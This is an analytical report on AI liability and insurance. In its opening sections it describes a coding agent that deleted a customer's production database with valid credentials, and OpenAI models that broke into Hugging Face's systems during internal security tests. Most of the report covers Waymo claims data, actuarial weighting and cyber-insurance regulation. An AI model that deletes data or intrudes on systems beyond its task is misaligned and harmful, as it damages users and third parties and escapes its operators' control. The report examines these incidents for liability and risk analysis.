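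Infosecurity Magazine notes that cyber policies usually assume an intruder, but here the agent used valid credentials. PocketOS could reply that valid credentials don't show that anyone approved the deletion. Whether that makes the access "unauthorised" depends on the policy's wording. A cyber policy that also covers system failure would be more likely to pay, as would AI cover that expressly includes an agent exceeding its authority. If the rental firms sought compensation, PocketOS could claim on its errors and omissions policy. Any of these policies might have a low limit for AI losses. Infosecurity Magazine gives the example of a $5 million policy that pays only $500,000 on an AI claim.

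Crane relied heavily on the agent's written "confession", in which it listed the rules it had broken. The confession is weak evidence of the cause, because a model's account of its own behaviour may not be faithful. Cursor's record of the session, the instructions in force, and Railway's log of the deletion request would be better evidence.

Railway and its customer, PocketOS, disagree about the access token the agent used. Crane says that all of Railway's tokens had full powers and that nothing warned him of this. Abdelwahab, writing for Railway in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, says that narrower tokens existed but concedes that the token creation process didn't make the choice obvious. The record of the token's creation and a copy of the creation screen as it looked that day could settle much of this. An insurer that had paid PocketOS would want both before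 trying to recover the money from Railway.

### Hugging Face: an intruder without a human attacker

In July 2026, during internal cybersecurity tests, OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) acknowledges that the models' actions were misaligned with the goals of their tasks.

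*When AI Goes Rogue* (2026), an analysis by Stewarts, a law firm that represents companies in disputes, says that typical cyber policies cover unauthorised access whoever or whatever is responsible. If Hugging Face has such a policy, it could pay for the company's response, data restoration and lost business.

It is harder to tell whether OpenAI's insurance would cover it. According to Stewarts, the operator's own cyber policy won't automatically cover an attack on someone else. Errors and omissions policies generally require a wrongful act, such as a failure to take reasonable steps to prevent or contain the breach. General liability insurance might cover claims from companies that had no contract with the operator, and directors' and officers' insurance might cover shareholders' claims that managers had neglected or misdescribed the risk. These possibilities are based on common policy wordings,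 because nobody outside the companies knows the terms of their policies.

Many policies exclude intentional acts. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI said the models were not malicious and were acting "in pursuit of solving the evaluation problem". Stewarts argues that intent is a state of the human mind, so a policyholder should resist any attempt to treat an agent's conduct as deliberate wrongdoing. An insurer could answer that people deliberately ran the tests. The National Law Review warns of a similar argument, that an injury isn't an insured "occurrence" if it results from the intentional deployment of AI. The policyholder seems to have the better case, because choosing to run a test is different from intending a break-in. But that case weakens if staff knew a break-in was likely.

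The records are therefore most important for establishing what staff knew and when. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed and failed to act on several warning signs. According to CyberScoop's *OpenAI*, the company traced the behaviour to more than two months before the breach. Internal alerts, messages and decisions from May and June would show whether OpenAI took reasonable steps. They would also matter to any insurer that sold or renewed a policy in those months.

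Outside reviewers have covered only part of this. OpenAI (2026) says the security firm CrowdStrike helped validate its understanding of what the models did. The AI safety organisations METR and Redwood Research published a 91-page analysis, but OpenAI had asked them to look only at 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). The public relies mainly on OpenAI's own 37-page report for the earlier weeks.

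An adjuster would need Hugging Face's logs as well. OpenAI learned that it was responsible when it asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials and heard that Hugging Face had already done so (Willison, 2026, *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*). Matching the two companies' records would also help the adjuster decide whether thousands of agent actions were one event or many, and so how many retentions and limits apply.

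### What can end approval or cover

For high-risk systems, the EU AI Act requires the provider to keep monitoring performance and to report serious incidents, in most cases within 15 days. The deployer must also monitor the system and keep its logs for at least six months. A substantial modification requires a new conformity assessment, unless the provider planned for the change in the original assessment. Certificates from notified bodies expire after four or five years at most, and authorities can order a provider to withdraw a system that breaks the rules. The refund agent isn't high-risk, but a new use could make it high-risk.

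Insurance can lapse faster than approval. Trout and colleagues propose quarterly tests and a full audit every year, with time to fix any faults in between. A policyholder that doesn't fix them would face a higher premium or lose its cover at renewal. If a policy makes certification a condition of cover, missing one quarterly test could leave the retailer uninsured mid-year.

Trout and colleagues cite the best-performing quarter of large US cyber insurers as evidence that continuing checks reduce losses. On average, the share of premiums these insurers paid out was 29% lower than the market's. But the group is defined by its low payouts, so it would be below the market's average even if the checks had no effect. Insurers' claims records from before and after they introduced such checks would be better evidence.

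A false statement in the application can also defeat a claim. In 2022, the insurer Travelers asked a US court to cancel the cyber policy of International Control Services, alleging that the company had overstated its use of multi-factor authentication. The company agreed to the cancellation. Many US states allow an insurer to cancel a policy over a material misstatement, sometimes even if it was innocent.

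The UK's Insurance Act 2015 treats honest mistakes less severely. Suppose the retailer carelessly understates how many of its requests come during sales, and the insurer charges $16,000 for the performance guarantee instead of $32,000. The insurer may then pay only half of a $60,000 claim. If it would have refused to offer the guarantee had it known the true figure, it can cancel the policy and return the premium. If the misstatement was deliberate or reckless, the insurer can cancel the policy and keep the premium.

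The rules on reporting changes after the policy begins also vary by country. English law imposes no general duty to report them, so any duty depends on the policy wording, whereas German law requires policyholders to report an increase in risk. A new model version might or might not count as a material change, so the retailer should ask its insurer to list the changes it must report, and should get the insurer's written agreement before switching the agent to a new model.

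## Whether the three properties predict safe use and insured losses

Testing every new model version and telling the insurer about it keeps a retailer's evidence current, but it doesn't show that good test results lead to fewer losses. If they don't, reliability, robustness and interpretability are a poor basis for deciding which AI systems firms may use and insure. Some critics think a good enough track record makes interpretability unnecessary. Others think all three properties matter less than the law and the insurance market.

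### Aspirin and the case for judging by results

The philosopher Alex John London argued in 2019 that medicine should not give up accuracy to get AI that doctors can explain. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it relieved pain, and they still don't know exactly why lithium steadies mood. They had good reason to use both drugs because patients who took them got better. Theories about mechanisms are often incomplete or wrong. In one trial in the late 1980s, heart attack survivors took drugs that suppress irregular heartbeats, which can precede sudden death. The drugs suppressed the heartbeats, but the patients who took them died at more than twice the rate of those on a placebo.

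Suppose an opaque program finds 90 of 100 tumours and an interpretable one finds 80 (invented figures). A hospital that insists on the interpretable program misses ten more tumours. London would choose the opaque one if developers have validated it for that task and doctors use it for nothing else. Schmid applies much the same argument to insurance, saying that people can judge generative AI by its predictive benefit.

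One reply is that a good record may not carry over to new conditions. Epic, a hospital software supplier, sold a program that warned of sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, and had reported an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83 for it. In 2021 Wong and colleagues tested the program on 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospital and measured 0.63. It missed two thirds of the patients with sepsis, although it raised an alert in 18% of all stays.

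London could point out that the Michigan team found the problem by measuring results, without looking inside the model, but this required thousands of outcomes. The news site STAT later reported that the program had used antibiotic orders as an input, so it could react to a doctor's suspicion of infection instead of anticipating it. A doctor who read the list of inputs might have objected before any hospital installed the program.

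The other reply is that institutions owe reasons to the people they make decisions about. Kate Vredenburgh argued in 2022 that people need explanations to stand up for their own interests. A customer who is refused a refund can't tell from the agent's 2% error rate whether her case was one of the errors. London's examples are treatments and diagnoses, where doctor and patient want the same thing, so this reply limits his argument to decisions that nobody needs to contest, rather than refuting it.

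In *AI vs. Human Drivers*, Schneier quotes a related objection that a drug company whose trial injures someone can't escape the rules on trials by pointing out that people would have died of cancer anyway. London's comparison with medicine therefore also counts against a developer who can show only a good average, because medicine requires controlled trials and consent as well.

### Waymo's insurance claims

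Waymo's driverless taxis are the best test of whether an AI system can be judged by its losses, because insurers already have claims data on human drivers. Waymo and the reinsurer Swiss Re have published two studies that compare the taxis' third-party liability claims, in which someone seeks compensation for damage or injury, with those of human drivers. This comparison does not require understanding how the software drives.

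The first study covered 3.8 million driverless miles in San Francisco and Phoenix. It compared Waymo with private cars from the same zip codes between 2016 and 2021, which had more than 600,000 claims over 125 billion miles (Insurance Journal, 2023). Waymo had 76% fewer property damage claims per mile and, according to Waymo (2023), no injury claims. Waymo's *New Swiss Re study* (2024) describes the second study, which covered 25.3 million miles in four cities and used a comparison group with 500,000 claims over 200 billion miles. Waymo had 88% fewer property claims and 92% fewer injury claims. Compared with newer cars (2018 to 2021 models) with features such as automatic emergency braking, the reductions were 86% and 90%.

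More recent data cover crashes instead of claims. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), from IIHS, a research institute run by American car insurers, compares Waymo's cars with human drivers on crashes that a person would normally report to the police. Waymo publishes its own count of crashes that injured anyone, regardless of fault. The table converts the published rates into numbers of events.

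| Data | Driverless miles | Event | Waymo | Human drivers over the same distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First claims study | 3.8 million | Property claims | 3 | 12 |
| First claims study | 3.8 million | Injury claims | 0 | About 4 |
| Second claims study | 25.3 million | Property claims | 9 | 78 |
| Second claims study | 25.3 million | Injury claims | 2 | 26 |
| IIHS | 50 million | Police-reportable crashes | 64 | About 200 |
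| Waymo | 271 million | Injury crashes | About 185 | About 1,025 |

The claims studies rest on very few claims. If we treat the human rate as exact, nine property claims are compatible with a reduction of 78% to 95%, and two injury claims with a reduction of 72% to 99%. Both injury claims were still open when Waymo announced the results. Even so, both ranges are well above zero, so chance can't explain the gap between Waymo and human drivers.

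The authors worked for Waymo, which gains from a good result, and Swiss Re, which may gain from a new market. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024) points out that the first study's estimate of how far the insured drivers had driven may be inaccurate. The estimate would have to be wrong by a factor of four to explain the whole difference in property claims.

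IIHS has no stake in Waymo's success, but its researchers had to use their own judgement. Until June 2025, companies had to report even trivial contacts. For *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) therefore read descriptions of 736 crashes involving automated vehicles and judged whether a reasonable person would have called the police to each one. They answered yes or maybe for 22%. Waymo's advantage would disappear only if they had wrongly dismissed about 140 of its driverless crashes. A smaller bias is possible, since they knew that every vehicle was automated.

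The comparison may also overstate Waymo's safety because of where it drives. Jacobs notes in *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* that half of Waymo's crashes were on streets with very low speed limits, compared with 8% of human drivers' crashes. The human average also includes people who were drunk, tired or distracted, so a careful driver might do better. The average is still the right comparison for an insurer that covers everyone.

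### How far the record carries over

Waymo's crash record in one city was a poor guide to its record in another. Its crash rate was 76% below the human rate in Phoenix but only 35% below it in San Francisco. An insurer that used the Phoenix results to price coverage in San Francisco would have expected 24 crashes for every 100 by human drivers, but there would have been 65. In Austin, where Waymo had driven little, its rate was 4% above the human rate.

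Lighting may matter too. *A matched case-control analysis of autonomous vs human-driven vehicle accidents* (Abdel-Aty and Ding, 2024) found that automated cars had fewer accidents than human drivers in most situations but more at dawn or dusk and while turning. The second Swiss Re study criticises this method because it compares accident records without the miles each group had driven, which makes it hard to tell a dangerous situation from a common one. Jacobs reports that a larger share of Waymo's crashes than of human drivers' crashes happened in the dark, but taxis may simply drive more at night.

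Insurers have a standard way to decide how much weight to give a short record. They blend it with a benchmark:

$$\text{estimate}=Z\times\text{own record}+(1-Z)\times\text{benchmark},\qquad Z=\sqrt{\frac{n}{1082}}$$

Here $n$ is the number of claims, and this traditional version gives full weight to a record of at least 1,082 claims. Waymo's nine property claims get a weight of 0.09. The estimate for the same distance is then 0.09 × 9 + 0.91 × 78, or about 72 claims, barely below the human figure of 78. This estimate is far too cautious, because nine claims are good evidence that the true figure is below 20. Safer drivers also need more miles to get full weight. Waymo would need about 3 billion miles to reach 1,082 claims, while human drivers would need only 350 million. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) applies this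 kind of weighting to driverless cars whose operating conditions change.

NAMIC, a trade association of American insurers, wants more data before its members charge less for automated miles. Washington (2026) reports in *IIHS Says Waymo Data Point to Lower Crash Rates in Limited Deployments* that it is asking for data on the frequency, severity and causes of losses, and on repair costs. The Swiss Re studies give only frequency. If a minor collision destroys an expensive sensor, a fleet could have fewer crashes and still cost more to repair.

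These results support London's point that once a system has a long record under known conditions, people can judge how safe it is there without understanding its inner workings. But somebody had to let the cars drive before they had a record, and because deaths are rare, the record provides little evidence about them. In 2016 the research organisation RAND calculated that a fleet would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show that it was no deadlier than human drivers. Waymo has now driven about that far, but Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles* reports that Waymo still has too few miles to analyse fatal crashes separately.

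The retailer can build a record more cheaply than Waymo could (the retailer and all figures about it are invented). For two months, the refund agent could propose a decision on every request while staff made the actual decisions. That would give about 33,000 results and narrow the 95% interval for a 2% error rate to between 1.85% and 2.15%. If no draft reply contained another customer's data, the rule of three would give an upper bound of about 18 disclosures a year, compared with 200 after the original test. That is still above the limit of two, so the retailer would still depend on the restricted lookup tool, which engineers can understand by reading it.

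### Security controls and cyber claims

Cyber insurers have had more time than AI insurers to learn whether their questions predict claims. In 2023 the insurance broker Marsh McLennan compared its customers' answers to a security questionnaire with their claims. Customers that had hardened their systems, for instance by switching off features they didn't need, were about 5.6 times less likely to have had an incident. Those using multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity at login, were only 1.4 times less likely to have had one. The insurer Coalition, which scans its policyholders' systems from outside, reported in 2024 that those with one type of Cisco security device exposed to the internet were almost five times as likely to make a claim.

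Some measurable features of a firm's security therefore predict claims. That doesn't prove that adding a control would prevent them, because a firm that hardens its systems probably does many other things well. The low figure for multi-factor authentication is also hard to interpret. Insurers had begun to refuse firms without it, so most of the remaining customers had some version of it, and comparing them would reveal little. Both companies also sell security services and benefit from findings that encourage firms to buy them.

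### Whether insurers make good regulators

A control can predict claims even if insurers do nothing to get firms to adopt it. The legal scholar Daniel Schwarcz and the cybersecurity scholar Josephine Wolff doubt that insurers do much to encourage adoption, writing that liability insurers are "unlikely to price coverage for AI safety risks" in ways that make firms reduce those risks (quoted in Trout 2026, *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*).

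They draw on the history of cyber insurance. For years, insurers relied on long questionnaires whose answers they couldn't verify and which did little to predict who would suffer a breach. Competition made this worse because an insurer that demanded more than its rivals lost customers. Many therefore asked for less, until heavy ransomware losses around 2020 allowed them all to become stricter. If one insurer made the retailer pay testers to attack the lookup tool and another asked only for a one-page form, the retailer would be tempted to choose the second.

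Secrecy was the other problem. Schwarcz, Wolff and their colleague Daniel Woods interviewed more than 60 people who deal with breaches and found that the lawyers in charge often told investigators not to write down their findings, so that nobody could use them in court. Insurers often supplied those lawyers. As a result, both the breached firm and its insurer learned less about how to prevent the next breach.

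Trout accepts much of this history but thinks cyber insurers have improved. They now scan policyholders' systems continuously and largely agree on which controls to require. He adds that even crude pricing can help, because premiums that rise with the number of requests an agent handles give firms a reason to limit risky uses. But that incentive is weak for the retailer, because its guarantee costs only eight cents a request ($16,000 for 200,000 requests), and a premium based only on volume would be the same with or without the restricted lookup tool.

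Trout also points out that cyber insurance is profitable, but insurers could make a profit by raising prices and excluding more losses, even if just as many breaches occurred. His historical evidence is better. After American states made employers liable for injuries at work in the 1910s, insurers sent inspectors and safety engineers into factories, and injury rates fell by half between 1926 and 1945. Machines and working practices also improved over that period, so it's hard to say how much of the fall was due to insurers. Trout says he completed this research before he joined AIUC.

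Lior (2022), in *Insuring AI*, is more optimistic still. She argues that insurers can regulate AI by requiring safety measures as a condition of cover under the policies firms already have. She expects firms to buy insurance because they expect to be sued, and argues that strict liability would ensure that they do. Insurers have since started to exclude AI from those policies. An insurer can't impose conditions on a risk it has excluded, so her plan now requires either new AI cover or a law against the exclusions.

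Tomei, Jain and Franklin (2025) also expect insurance to change behaviour. In *AI Governance through Markets*, they give the example of commercial landlords who faced rising premiums. Some installed new roofs, which made damage less likely. Others accepted higher deductibles, which lowered their premiums without making their buildings safer. The retailer could respond to an expensive quote in either way.

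Trout's and Lior's arguments both depend on liability law. An insurer pays only for harm the policyholder has to compensate, so it has no financial reason to prevent other harm. For example, a customer who wrongly loses $60 and never complains costs the insurer nothing. Trout therefore wants laws that assign liability clearly and force companies to disclose incidents. Schwarcz and Wolff hold a similar view, and disagree with him mainly about how much insurers will achieve once such laws exist.

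### When an identical system becomes harder to insure

A legal change could raise losses without changing the refund agent's reliability, robustness or interpretability. Suppose a court ruled that every customer wrongly denied a refund could claim an extra $500. If a third of the agent's 4,000 errors a year were wrongful denials and all those customers claimed, the ruling would cost about $667,000 a year, nearly three times as much as all the wrong refunds do now.

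According to Trout, insurers lost $32.5 billion in the attacks of 11 September 2001, then cut their terrorism cover or stopped selling it, and major construction projects came to a halt. Office towers were no weaker than the day before, but insurers had changed their view of how much they could lose at once.

Accumulation risk has the same effect for AI, because an insurer can't infer it from any one agent's scores. Trout and colleagues add that the worst AI incidents have become more serious, from invented refund policies in 2022 to lawsuits over deaths in 2025, even though reliability improved somewhat in those years. People had begun to rely on AI for more important things. Higher reliability scores can therefore accompany larger losses.

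The objection that there is too little loss data to insure AI is weaker. Trout replies that every new risk starts without a claims history, and that testing an AI system is much cheaper than testing a nuclear power station. By the 1970s, nuclear insurers expected one serious incident per about 400 years of reactor operation, while a government report estimated one per 20,000 years. He says the insurers were right to within an order of magnitude. Serious nuclear accidents are too rare to check this more precisely, but the example shows that insurers can make useful estimates from engineering knowledge.

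### The missing study

Tests can replace a claims history only if their scores predict claims, which nobody has yet shown. No published study links AI systems' scores for robustness or interpretability to their insurance claims. The Waymo studies compare Waymo's claims with those of human drivers, but they don't examine which test results would have predicted Waymo's claims. Trout and colleagues want insurers to use evaluation scores as "quasi-actuarial data". This is reasonable when insurers have nothing better, but they would have to guess how large a discount to give for a good score.

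A proper study would start with scores measured before the policy began, on the version each firm deployed. The insurers would need a common definition of a claim and the number of requests each agent handled. They would also need to record every change of model, since a score from January may not apply to the system in use by June. For interpretability, which has no accepted score, researchers could measure how well staff predict the agent's errors, or how often replaying a failure reveals its cause.

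The study would have to be fairly large. To distinguish yearly claim rates $p_1$ and $p_2$ with an 80% chance of success at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs about

$$n\approx\frac{7.84\,\bigl[p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)\bigr]}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

policyholders. If 20% of firms with low robustness scores claim each year and 10% of firms with high ones, that is about 200 in each group. For rarer losses, such as disclosures, with rates of 2% and 1%, it is about 2,300.

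These numbers hold only if firms' losses are independent, which is doubtful when three companies supply most of the models. If the high-scoring firms all used one model and the low-scoring firms another, a single bad update could decide which group lost more. Researchers should compare firms that use the same model in the same year, so that a fault in the model affects both groups.

No single insurer is likely to have enough policyholders. Trout and colleagues propose a shared database of incidents and cite the Closed Claims Project, in which American anaesthetists pooled malpractice claims from many insurers. In 1989 its reviewers judged that better monitoring equipment could have prevented nearly a third of the injuries in 1,175 claims. They couldn't calculate how often injuries happened, because they had no count of the operations that went well. An AI database that collected only incidents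 couldn't be used to calculate incident rates either.

### Refusing to insure uncertified systems

Some proposals would set thresholds without waiting for this evidence. *AI Deployment Authorisation* (Saparning, 2026) proposes that every AI system in a high-risk use have a digital certificate that regulators and insurers can check as a licence to operate. An assessor would score the system from 0 to 100 on risk, alignment with human goals, effects on third parties, human control and auditability. The system would be approved only if its lowest score met the threshold for that country and use, so a good score could not make up for a bad one. The rule works only if a good score for risk means that the system is safe.

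Interpretability is not among the five. Auditability comes closest, but it concerns logs and the origin of data, which may not show why a system made a decision.

A stricter position is that insurers should refuse to cover any system without such a certificate. This would stop them from competing by lowering their requirements, and few firms would risk running an important system uninsured. Trout also wants insurers to require a robust safety standard before they issue a policy. But some firms would go without cover, and the people they harmed might get nothing. The refund agent could lose its cover because it had no certificate, even if its lookup tool had withstood every attack.

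Refusing to insure uncertified systems would also make it harder to find out whether certificates work, because there would be no claims from those systems to compare. If insurers covered both kinds of system for a few years, charged more for uncertified ones and pooled their claims data, they would learn whether certified systems cause smaller losses.
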